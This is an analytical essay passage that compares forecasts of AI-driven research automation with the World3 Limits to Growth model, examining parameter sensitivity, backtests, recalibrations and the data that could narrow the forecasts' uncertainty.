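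A forecast is much less sensitive to the form of its equation when the quantity it extrapolates has less far to grow. In mid-2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, it would take 18 months. Reaching Lifland's ten-year time horizon had required 16 doublings, and the same change to the curve had cut that forecast from 73 months to 37.

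Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizon and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. This is some reassurance about the choice of measure, but the three calculations share the rest of the model, including the equations for how computing power and software progress drive capability. If those equations are wrong, all three dates could be wrong.

### Missing brakes and missing accelerators

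World3's critics mostly wanted to add ways for people to adapt as resources ran short, such as discovery, substitution, recycling and cleaner industry. These all delay or prevent the collapse. A reader who knew this could treat World3's standard run as a pessimistic case and ask how much better the world might do.

No such rule works for the AI models, because some of their omissions make AI progress look too fast and others make it look too slow. The old forecast left out diminishing returns and the computing power that experiments need, and adding them moved the predicted arrival of AI later. But the new model still leaves out automated chip research and production, which would speed up its later stages. Lifland and colleagues adjust for such gaps outside the equations. Brendan Halstead, for example, wanted to allow for unknown steps that take time however many AIs are working, so a quarter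 of Halstead's runs take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Halstead also set a maximum length for many runs, to represent automated chip production. These limits add both a delay and a speedup to the forecast, but they can't show how a policy would change either.

Stavins's distinction between minerals and fish suggests which adaptations to expect in the AI race. A company that runs short of chips pays more for them, so it has a reason to find methods that use fewer. A company that cuts its safety testing to get ahead puts everyone at risk but would suffer only part of the harm. Companies will therefore probably adapt to scarce chips without anyone planning it, while caution may need a law or an agreement. World3's critics could point to two centuries of markets responding to scarcity, which supports the expectation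 that companies will adapt to scarce chips but not that they will become more cautious.

The missing loop also matters for policy. In METR's model, freezing a company's computing power makes the growth rate of its software fall much faster. With β at zero, as the first *AI 2027* forecast implicitly assumed, the growth rate would keep rising by about 18 percent a year despite the freeze. An official who relied on METR's values could expect the freeze to delay progress considerably, while one who set β to zero would conclude that an agreement limiting chips also had to cover software research.

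## Parameters that data cannot settle

Whether a freeze on chips would do much to slow AI research depended on β, the parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find. Measurement can settle some disputes over parameters. For example, a company can learn how long its chips last by counting the ones it scraps. But nobody can measure how industry will fare once most of the world's resources are gone, because that hasn't happened yet. Any curve for the cost of extraction that starts out as flat as World3's produces the same history while resources are plentiful, however steeply it rises afterward.

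### Many settings, one history

Records can also fail to reveal a parameter that has mattered all along. The data center grows by 20 percent a year if the company adds 40 percent and scraps 20, but also if it adds 30 and scraps 10. Figures for total capacity show only the difference between additions and scrapping. If the company stops buying, capacity falls by 20 percent a year in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

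World3's industrial capital has the same problem, because a longer lifetime can offset lower productivity. Each pair of values below gives the same growth while resources are plentiful.

| Lifetime of capital | Capital needed per dollar of yearly output | Growth with plentiful resources | Growth with 30 percent of resources left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $2.41 | 4.6 percent | −2.3 percent |
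| 14 years | $3.00 | 4.6 percent | −1.0 percent |
| 20 years | $3.67 | 4.6 percent | 0.0 percent |

Official capital statistics are of limited help here because statisticians usually estimate the stock by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation at an assumed rate.

The more parameters a model has, the more combinations of their values fit the data. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn that a model with enough adjustable parameters will eventually give the right answers for the situation it was trained on, but may give entirely wrong ones if that situation changes. World3's makers did not rely on the model's fit to the years 1900 to 1975. In *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), a history of the first global models, Donella Meadows answered for the team that such a match was not difficult to achieve.

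### Ten percent in 1975

In the best-known test of World3's parameters, from 1976, P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh changed each parameter slightly, noted how much the main results changed, and then changed the most influential parameters together. They found that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 averts the population collapse, according to Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. Heath and colleagues reproduce runs that change the capital-output ratio, the share of industrial output that goes to consumption, and the average lifetime of industrial capital. Vermeulen and de Jongh tested both increases and decreases.

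All three numbers appear in the growth equation for industrial capital, which shows why they are so powerful. With plentiful resources, it gives these results:

| Change to the three parameters | Added per year | Worn out per year | Growth per year | Capital after 25 years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in industry's favor | 14.5 percent | 6.5 percent | 8.0 percent | 6.9 |
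| None | 11.7 percent | 7.1 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.1 |
| 10 percent against industry | 9.4 percent | 7.9 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.4 |

Growth is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in them can produce a large error in growth. Faster growth also uses up resources sooner, so it isn't clearly better for the people in the model. Thissen (1976), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, traced the pattern of growth and decline to a few assumptions about capital and resources.

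Because the changes begin in 1975, they leave the simulated history before that year untouched, and no data available at the time could have counted against them. But such a change can also represent a decision, such as consuming a tenth less or building machines that last a tenth longer. The *Limits* team's own stable run included longer-lasting machines. Read that way, the result is evidence against the collapse being certain and offers some hope of preventing it. Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, think that early studies, this one in particular, reached some wrong conclusions because they treated the parameters too generically.

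Heath and colleagues varied all the parameters at once and ran the model a million times. They varied a parameter more if the original team had less evidence for it, using a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent for parameters that rested on intuition or a single source. By 2030, population across the middle 90 percent of runs differed by up to 3.76 billion, more than half the standard run's peak. Yet over 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run, and only a few avoided a sharp decline.

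The two studies are compatible. Vermeulen and de Jongh picked three powerful parameters and moved them together, which random draws seldom do. If the three varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, all of them would be at least 10 percent off in a given direction in about one run out of 250. Escape from collapse is therefore rare among the runs, but not necessarily in the world. Heath and colleagues call the spread they gave to poorly documented parameters essentially arbitrary. Real parameters may also move together, since a society that consumes less might well build things to last. The model also has no renewable resources, which Heath and colleagues think nearly guarantees a collapse whatever the parameter values.

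Fitting the model to newer data doesn't remove the difficulty. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) did this, and the recalibrated model still projected collapse. The lifetime of industrial capital was among the parameters that changed most. The data came from a world that was still growing, so they could correct the simulated growth much better than the simulated decline.

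### The pattern and the dates

World3's makers had an answer to complaints about uncertain numbers. They wrote in 1972 that they were "interested only in the broad behavior modes of the population-capital system" (quoted in Turner 2008), so an error that moved the collapse by 20 years would not have troubled them much.

Donella Meadows later explained that the team called a parameter sensitive only if changing it altered the policy they would recommend. Many changes could move the modeled world population in 2000 by 25 percent either way, but very few could make an unstable world stable or turn a helpful policy into a harmful one. Meadows admitted that some of the numbers were "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude." Still, the team believed its estimates of physical limits could be ten times too high or too low without changing the general conclusions.

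This definition is a good one for anyone who has to choose a policy, and it answers many objections to World3's dates, though not the one from Vermeulen and de Jongh, whose changes switched the model from collapse to no collapse. The team had also wanted the model to be sensitive where they expected the real world to be, so they were partly testing it against their own expectations. Meadows seems to have seen this danger, and recommended that sponsors give every model to its strongest ideological enemies.

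### One parameter, 21 years

For AI, the date is often what people need to know. A government that expects AI to take over coding in 2049 has time to train inspectors and negotiate a treaty. If it expects this in 2028, it will mostly have to use the laws and staff it already has.

One parameter of the AI Futures Model sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. METR found that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Past data barely constrain it because the first few doublings look much the same whatever its value, as with the curves for the *AI 2027* forecast. METR suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

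METR's own model doesn't use the time horizon, and its forecast depends most on two other parameters, β and the speed of automation v. The lower v is, the more AI has to improve to automate the next part of the work. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of METR's range for v, and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 years at the slow end.

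Neither parameter alone delays the forecast date by much. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date for 99 percent automation is 2034. Only a high β together with slow automation puts the median after 2036. The split between labor and computing power has little effect because METR expects both to grow fast.

These results depend on the ranges METR chose. A parameter with a narrow range will look unimportant, and one the modeler has fixed won't appear in the results. For example, METR assumed that extra work on one research task can't make up for missing work on another, so its test could not show how much that assumption matters. A backtest, which checks a model against data not used to build it, would be more convincing. METR would like to run one on the years before 2026 but doubts that it is feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

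### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI could soon supply enormous amounts of research labor, while chips take longer to make. How much the extra labor achieves depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If companies use 2 percent more computing per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the elasticity is 2. Plentiful labor can largely make up for scarce chips when the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, but when it is below 1 and they are complements, the shortage of chips limits what any amount of labor can do. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

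Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If labor and computing are substitutes, software growth explodes when λ, which measures how much of extra research effort turns into progress, is greater than β. They consider that possible. If the two are complements, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

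They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their equation uses computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labor strong substitutes. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models and gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

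The opposite answers come from the same spending behavior. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If the input is full-scale experiments, then its price was rising, and companies spent more on it because they could not do without it.

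Both versions have weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-scale experiments in their data therefore never changes, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

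Even if better records gave a correct estimate for 2014 to 2024, it might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Computing per researcher rose steeply in that decade, whereas in an explosion labor would multiply and chips would stay scarce. Nobody has seen how companies behave under those conditions.

The table shows how much this matters in a case where AI automates 99 percent of research, which makes effective labor 100 times as large, while the number of chips stays the same. The other values are the middle ones used earlier for METR's model.

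| Elasticity | Who uses or estimates it | Growth of research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting computing power | 9.1-fold |
| 1 | METR | 2.5-fold |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Model, middle value | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting experiments (rounded up) | None |

METR argues that setting the elasticity at 1 instead of the AI Futures Model's slightly lower value hardly affects its forecast, and the middle rows support this. The more extreme values in the outer rows do make a difference, especially for an official who wants to limit chips. If the elasticity is near zero, a limit on chips would hold back automated research almost completely. At 2.58, research could speed up a great deal despite the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this question by modeling only how AI replaces human thinking and leaving out shortages of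 computing for experiments.

### Three routes to one date

Besides the time horizon, the AI Futures Project now uses coding uplift and company revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Both methods also rely on uncertain numbers. The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index. The forecasters extend that curve and guess how much revenue a company will have when it first has an Automated Coder. Companies count their revenue carefully, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing they devote to customers.

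The forecasters prefer coding uplift because they have a clearer idea of what level would correspond to an Automated Coder, but the present level is much less clear. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4. Kokotajlo's figure is 2. Anthropic's surveys also suggested that the part of uplift above 1 was doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months once corrected for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

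If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, these choices have the following effect:

| Present uplift | Months to go, doubling every 3.5 months | Months to go, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

The spread is wide, but far smaller than 21 years, and it comes mostly from uncertainty about the present, which people can measure. A wrong forecast would also show up soon, because Kokotajlo's numbers imply an uplift of 3 after five months and 5 after ten. That is an improvement over a parameter whose effect lies mostly in the future, although extending any of the three trends still assumes that it will continue.

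The agreement among uplift, revenue and time horizon is less impressive because Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three. He chose them before calculating the dates, which rules out deliberate matching, but someone who already expects the Automated Coder around 2028 may find values that lead to that date more plausible. The forecasters admit that they might have favored their existing views without noticing, and Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing its parameters. Agreement would mean more if a different person had set the parameters for each method without seeing the other results. Lifland and Kokotajlo share a model and nearly all their evidence, yet the gap between their forecasts has stayed about the same size, which Lifland finds somewhat worrying.

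### Measurements worth making

Some of these parameters would yield to fairly ordinary research.

| Parameter | What would narrow it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | Controlled trials; records of real coding sessions | Work that people refuse to do without AI |
| Speed of automation, v | The same trials and surveys, repeated; old and new models tried on the same work | The last few percent of tasks |
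| Diminishing returns, β | Companies' figures for software efficiency and research effort | Whether the rate changes when AI does the research |
| Substitution of labor for computing | Companies' spending on each; experiments that vary a team's chips | Conditions with far more labor per chip |
| Change in the doubling time | Time horizons for tasks that take people weeks or months | Still longer tasks |

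Repeated trials look like the best value. If AI automates 37.5 percent of research and effective compute grows 13-fold in a year, the automated share in METR's model rises to 52 percent if automation is slow, 60 percent with the middle value and 77 percent if it is fast. Research labor speeds up by factors of 2.1, 2.5 and 4.3 respectively. A trial accurate to within 25 percent could tell the fast case from the other two after one year. Surveys are cheaper, but respondents probably exaggerate, as the gap between 1.2 and 4 suggests. Surveys can still show the trend if people exaggerate about as much each time.

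Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list figures that companies could feasibly publish: how fast software efficiency is growing inside each company, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Using the data already available, they calculate that AI progress would accelerate without additional people or chips if one more point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, but it relies on the speed-ups that engineers report and could be well off. They also see signs that the effect is getting stronger, so the figure may not stay below the threshold next year.

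An experiment on chips would have to be run by an AI company. The company could give randomly chosen research teams half their usual computing power, or many more AI assistants, and compare their discoveries with those of other teams. It could also imitate an intelligence explosion on a small scale by giving a few teams a great many assistants and very few chips. But testing an idea may take less computing power in a small project than on the largest models, and a full-scale experiment would cost about as much as the research itself.

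## World3 against fifty years of data

Several researchers have compared World3's curves with data from after 1972, and most of them report close agreement. The value of that agreement depends on whether they backtested the model, comparing it unchanged with new data, or recalibrated it, adjusting its parameters to make the curves match the data better. After a recalibration, those data can no longer show whether the model was right. Either procedure can produce a good fit, which only means that the simulated curve lies close to the observed one.

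### Thirty years, then forty

Graham Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, carried out the first full backtest. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three runs of the original model: the standard run and the 1972 versions of "comprehensive technology" and "stabilized world." The *Limits* team had tuned the model to the years before 1970, so Turner left them out. The standard run matched the data most closely overall.

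| Variable | Data | Standard run in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | United Nations figures | Very close |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | Within about 5 percent |
| Industrial output per person | United Nations production index | Within 15 percent |
| Services per person | Electricity use; literacy | Close to electricity use, well above literacy |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | About 15 percent too high |
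| Resources left | Two estimates for fossil fuels | About 5 percent below the lower estimate |

In the other two runs, people have far more food and services in 2000 than they actually had, and pollution is less than half the observed level. But both runs assume sweeping measures that the world did not take, such as strict pollution control from 1975, so their poor fit shows mainly that history took a different course. Turner calls the comparison as much a test of the scenarios as of the model.

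Every run was also still growing in 2000, so the data could not test the collapse. Turner nevertheless saw "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse, reasoning that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would have spread through the feedback loops and thrown off several curves at once. The population figures are a counterexample. Birth and death rates both fell further than in the standard run, but the two errors canceled out, which hid them in the total population.

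*On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (Turner 2012) and *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) extended the comparison to 2010, and the standard run again fitted best. In that run, industrial output per person begins to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate rises from 2020, and population falls by half a billion a decade from about 2030. Turner suggested that the 2008 financial crisis might be an early stage of the collapse, though the industrial data ended in 2007, before the crisis and about eight years before the simulated decline.

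Turner also checked the mechanism behind the decline. Oil companies use energy to extract energy, and the ratio of what they get to what they use is the energy return on investment. If machinery in the oil industry uses about as much energy as machinery elsewhere, then

share of capital that goes to obtaining resources ≈ 1 ÷ energy return on investment

Estimates for oil range from 10 to 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10 percent. In World3, the share is 10 percent when half the resources remain, and Turner put conventional oil at roughly that point. He concluded that the mechanism behind the collapse was visible in the real world.

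The data match only the early part of the curve, where the slope is gentle. In World3, extraction takes half of all capital once 30 percent of the resources remain, which by the same formula implies an energy return of 2. Turner also tried a curve on which better technology holds the share below 10 percent until the resources are nearly gone. With this curve, collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. The evidence available in 2014 was not enough to distinguish between the two curves.

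### Four scenarios that all fit

Gaya Herrington, whose thesis on World3 appeared under the name Branderhorst, repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and published the results as a journal article in 2021. Herrington used the 2004 version of the model and added "business as usual 2," the scenario with twice the resources. There were ten variables, including two that the 2004 version had introduced, human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of people's total demand on nature). Like Turner, Herrington used three measures of fit:

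value gap = (model − data) ÷ data, in the latest year

gap in rate of change = (change in model − change in data) ÷ change in data, over the last five years

average gap = √(mean of (model − data)²) ÷ mean of data, at five-year steps from 1990

Herrington accepted a fit if the gaps stayed within 20, 50 and 20 percent respectively. The measures can give very different results. If the observed value rises from 100 to 102 while the simulated one rises from 100 to 104, the value gap is 2 percent, but the gap in rate of change is 100 percent.

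The data were close to all four scenarios on the value measures, with nearly every variable except pollution within 20 percent. Herrington then counted how often each scenario came closest, counting a tie for each scenario involved.

| Scenario | Variables for which it came closest | What happens later in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 4 | Collapse from scarce resources |
| Business as usual 2 | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
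| Comprehensive technology | 7 | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly |
| Stabilized world | 3 | No collapse |
| None | 2 | – |

The two scenarios with the highest counts lead to quite different futures but hardly differ before 2020, so their good fit could not show which future was coming. A government could have cited the same data to justify saving resources if it expected the first scenario, or prioritizing pollution control if it expected the second.

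Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, because it does in both of the closest scenarios. That conclusion depends on the model being right about what comes next, which the comparison did not test. Herrington was more cautious about the ranking of the scenarios and warned that a single new data point could change it. For instance, "comprehensive technology" came closest on human welfare only because its gap in rate of change was 40 percent, within the limit of 50, while two other scenarios had gaps of 62 and 67 percent. The gap in rate of change also differed greatly between the two publications. For the death rate under "business as usual," it was −109 percent in Branderhorst and −12 percent in the article.

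Still, only the gaps in rate of change give early evidence about the turning point. A gap of −100 percent means the simulated curve is flat, and a gap below that means it is moving in the opposite direction from the data. Under "business as usual," the gap was −342 percent for food per person and −152 percent for welfare, so both had begun to fall in the model while they were still rising in the world. For industrial output per person, the two sets of data gave gaps of −107 and −90 percent, so simulated output had leveled off while real output kept growing. The gaps in value for these variables were all 15 percent or less because the curves had only just begun to diverge.

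Branderhorst also reran Turner's comparison on the 1972 model. In 2014, Turner had found the standard run closest for six variables and "comprehensive technology" closest for three. With the newer data, the standard run was closest for three and comprehensive technology for four. Turner's clearest result, that the world was following the standard run and no other, no longer held after only a few years.

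### Refitting the model

Other researchers have changed the parameters instead. In 2015, Pasqualino, Jones, Monasterolo and Phillips recalibrated the 2004 version. According to Branderhorst, they found that society had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than it does in the "business as usual 2" scenario. They did not run the recalibrated model beyond the present, so they had no new date for a collapse.

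Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3 in 2023, using 35 parameters and eight data series that mostly covered the last 50 years. A program varied one parameter at a time over a wide range, kept the value that gave the smallest average gap between model and data, and repeated this until the improvement leveled off. The overall gap shrank by 18 percent compared with "business as usual." The fit improved for population, industrial output, pollution, services and the ecological footprint, but worsened for food, resources and human welfare.

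For food and four other series, they compared yearly growth rates instead of levels, which is a harder test. The food score of 1.11 after refitting means the typical error in the growth rate was larger than the average growth rate. For industrial output, refitting cut the error from 81 to 47 percent of average growth. A curve can stay close to the data for decades and still match their rate of change poorly, and an analyst needs to know that rate near a turning point.

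Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe:

| Parameter | Listed old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Delay in noticing a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labor force | 75 percent | 102 percent |
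| Resources in 1900 (trillion units) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The first row is probably a mistake. With a lifetime of two years, World3's industrial capital would shrink by 38 percent a year even with plentiful resources, and the model would never reproduce the 20th century. The actual value in the 2004 version is 14 years, so the lifetime rose by about 9 percent. That makes the delay in pollution the largest real change, and it puts the pollution peak about 50 years later. The labor figure is impossible, since no more than 100 percent of people can work. The program selected values that gave a better match and did not check whether they were possible.

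Refitting World3 to historical data is not a backtest. Turner observed that the curves for 1970 to 2000 are roughly second-degree polynomials, each of which can be defined by three numbers. If that roughly holds for 50 years, about 24 numbers would describe eight series, fewer than the 35 parameters available to match them. Nebel and colleagues could have fitted the model to data up to 2000, frozen the parameters and compared the results with the next two decades. Instead, they used all the years for fitting, so only data from later years could test the result.

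The refitted model also depends on where the search began. A search that started from the resource stock in "business as usual" ended slightly below that stock, while one that started from twice as much ended about 30 percent above the "business as usual" level, with a slightly better fit. Fifty years of data therefore did not pin down the initial resource stock, which determines when resources run short. Nebel and colleagues found "business as usual" slightly closer to the data than "business as usual 2." Herrington had ranked them the other way around, although both studies used the 2004 version of World3 and similar data.

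### The slump that did not come

In the refitted model, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, higher but earlier than in "business as usual." Resource depletion then causes a general collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warned against relying on the date, and noted that actual industrial growth had slowed but not turned into decline. They also pointed to a falling human development index from 2019 and a higher death rate in 2020. The death rate in the standard run also rises from about 2020, but because food and health services run short, whereas the actual increase came from a pandemic, which the model does not include.

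Two years later, Berndt Warm entered the same parameters and got the same curves, with industrial output collapsing by 2025. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reports that no such slump occurred. World motor vehicle production, which Warm uses to measure industry, had peaked in 2017 and was near another peak in 2025. Vehicles are a narrow and partly subsidized measure of industry, and Warm compiled the 2025 figure personally. The United Nations index of industrial production, which Nebel and colleagues used for the fit, would give a better test. But a general industrial collapse without a fall in car production would be strange, so the refitted run probably at least put the collapse too early.

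Population data can't test that run yet, because its modeled population peaks a few years later than in "business as usual," where the peak comes around 2030. The United Nations estimated that world population was about 8.2 billion in 2024 and still growing.

Warm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data behind the refit, and raised the resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units to match vehicle production. This moved the peak to about the present. The correction is reasonable, but it is another recalibration. A fifth more resources postpones exhaustion by at most four or five years when use grows by 4 percent a year, according to the formula for how long a reserve lasts. If industry is still growing in 2030, somebody could add another fifth and again find the world at its peak. Warm admits that three different stock sizes fit the vehicle data about equally well and that production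 figures for 2026 to 2028 will be needed to choose among them.

### What stands for resources and pollution

The causes of collapse are the hardest parts of World3 to compare with data. Nobody knows the total amount of resources people could ever extract, so the studies use fossil fuels, sometimes with metals, as a proxy. Turner's estimates for energy ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules. In 2000, 76 percent of the resources remained by the low estimate and 91 percent by the high one. All three of Turner's scenarios fell between or near these bounds, so the resource data could not be strong evidence against any of them.

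Turner chose the wide range to be fair to critics who thought resources were plentiful. By 2019 the difference was larger. In Branderhorst's rerun of the 1972 model, the standard run's fraction of remaining resources was 27 to 45 percent below all five estimates. Jorgen Randers, a member of the original team, also conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. This is evidence against the standard run's timing and the main reason to take "business as usual 2" seriously.

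But Herrington's comparison could not use resources to choose between those two scenarios, which differ only in the assumed size of the initial resource stock. Herrington scaled the stock to 1 in 1900 in both and reports that they then follow the same curve, even though the larger stock should look fuller after a century of similar use.

For pollution, the studies mostly rely on carbon dioxide. Its concentration rose only about 13 percent between 1970 and 2000, from 326 to 370 parts per million. Turner subtracted 300, roughly the level of 1900, because World3 starts with no pollution in that year. The remainder grew 2.7-fold, close to the model's threefold rise. Subtracting the preindustrial level of about 280 would have given a twofold rise, and the standard run would have been about 60 percent too high. Turner's choice follows the model's definition, but a fit that depends this much on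 the level subtracted is weak evidence.

Herrington added plastic waste as a measure of pollution. The simulated pollution was 20 percent below the plastics data and 64 percent above the carbon dioxide data. Branderhorst replies that the comparison understates the danger, because a crisis could occur with much less carbon dioxide than "business as usual 2" implies. This may well be true, but the prediction of harm would then rest on climate science and not on World3's equations. In the model, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by 10 percent, and pollution at two or three times the 1970 level has almost no effect. The observed increase is still in the range that is harmless in the model, so the data can't test the part of the curve that produces the collapse.

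### Would a ruler have done as well?

Herrington wrote in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that no other model known to Herrington had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. A fair comparison needs a simple rival. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people and was adding some 75 million a year. Extending that year's figures to 2020 gives the following:

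| Forecast from 1970 | Population in 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 1972 model | 7.3 billion | −7 percent |
| 75 million more people every year | 7.45 billion | −4 percent |
| 2 percent growth every year | 10 billion | +28 percent |

A straight-line projection does slightly better than World3. But an analyst in 1970, after decades of accelerating growth, would have had little reason to draw one, and World3 easily beats the constant percentage growth rate that many people would have chosen. The model deserves some credit for projecting a slowdown in population growth before much of one had occurred.

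Almost any forecast passes for a variable that changes little. If a series rises by less than 25 percent over the whole period, a forecast of no change stays within Herrington's limit of 20 percent. Scaling also makes the limit easier to meet. Herrington scaled many series to equal the model's value in 1990, and the welfare data to equal it in 2000, so the curves had only two or three decades to diverge.

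Turner replies to such objections that World3 produces all its curves from one set of linked equations, whereas an extrapolator draws each line separately. This is an advantage, because a line for population can't show what would happen if parents had fewer children or industry polluted less. But matching the trends under policies that never changed doesn't test whether World3 gets those effects right.

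R. Castro replied to Turner in 2012 that it was premature to argue from simulation models that collapse was imminent. According to Turner, the objection concerned World3's sensitivity to its parameters, especially the old finding that changing three of them by 10 percent each averts the collapse. Turner reran that test and found that the changes only delayed the collapse, with industrial output per person staying constant for decades and then declining. On Turner's reading, the critics had unknowingly built part of the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people limit their consumption.

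Turner added that an oversensitive model could not have matched 40 years of data. His argument holds for the particular changes that the critics had tried. Those changes would have made industrial capital more than twice or less than half as large after 25 years, and errors of that size would have been visible in the comparison with the data. The argument fails for parameters whose effects cancel out during growth, such as the lifetime and productivity of capital.

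### Growth and its end

A planner in 1972 who used the standard run to estimate population, food or industrial output a generation ahead would have been reasonably accurate. Such estimates help in deciding how many schools or power stations the world will need. Their accuracy also supports the *Limits* team's view that growth would continue for decades without a major change in policy, and it refutes critics who thought the model too crude to follow the world economy.

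World3 has a weaker record on the turning point. Industrial decline begins in about 2015 in the standard run and by 2025 in the refitted one, but neither forecast and its timing proved correct. The *Limits* team never claimed that such dates were reliable, and its broader claim that growth will end before 2100 remains open. But a planner who cut investment in 2014 because they expected the collapse would have acted at least a decade too early.

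Better evidence about the cause could come before a collapse. If scarce resources are going to end growth, the share of capital that goes to extraction should climb well beyond 10 percent while industry is still expanding. If pollution is going to end growth, harvests and health should suffer first. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, the warning sign would be a rising share of output spent on pollution control, recycling and soil protection. Statistical agencies could track all of these measures, which would distinguish the scenarios sooner than another comparison of population curves.

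## AI models against events

World3's critics and defenders have had half a century of data to argue over. The oldest of the four AI models dates from 2023, and AI did so little AI research before 2025 that nobody could observe the feedback loop. Until late 2026, most of the evidence was about the models' inputs and the dates they predicted. The first evidence about the loop itself appeared in November 2026.

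### New inputs, same equations

In 2023, Davidson's takeoff model gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating only the model's inputs moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier.

This doesn't show that the equations were right. Davidson had to guess how fast investors would increase their spending, and a wrong guess wouldn't mean the model's structure was wrong. But the model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort. If algorithms improved faster than the actual effort should have made them, a parameter or an equation inside the model was wrong too. One test would be to enter what companies spent from 2023 to 2026 and compare the calculated progress with the observed progress. Rerunning the model with updated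 rates gives a new date but doesn't test the model.

A plain extrapolation has done at least as well so far. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg extended the growth of computing power until it matched the human brain, and both got a date in the late 2020s. Their method has no feedback loop. It also isn't reliable, since Hans Moravec, another of its pioneers, used it to predict 2010 and later 2040. But if human-level AI arrives before 2030, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts will have been a decade closer than the original takeoff model's.

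### Running a forecast backward

When titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backward, its formula for how much AI speeds up research gave about 0.6 for 2022, where 1 is the pace of 2024. This implies that AI made research two-thirds faster between 2022 and 2024. But Jurkovic, one of the two forecasters, had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent in those years.

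The clash comes from an error in this formula, which the forecasters later corrected. The error let the speed-up fall below 1, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down in 2022. The corrected formula gives 1.03 where the old one gives 0.6.

Running a model backward requires no new data, and in this case it revealed an error that few readers of the forward run would have noticed. But it can't show that an equation consistent with the past will hold in the future.

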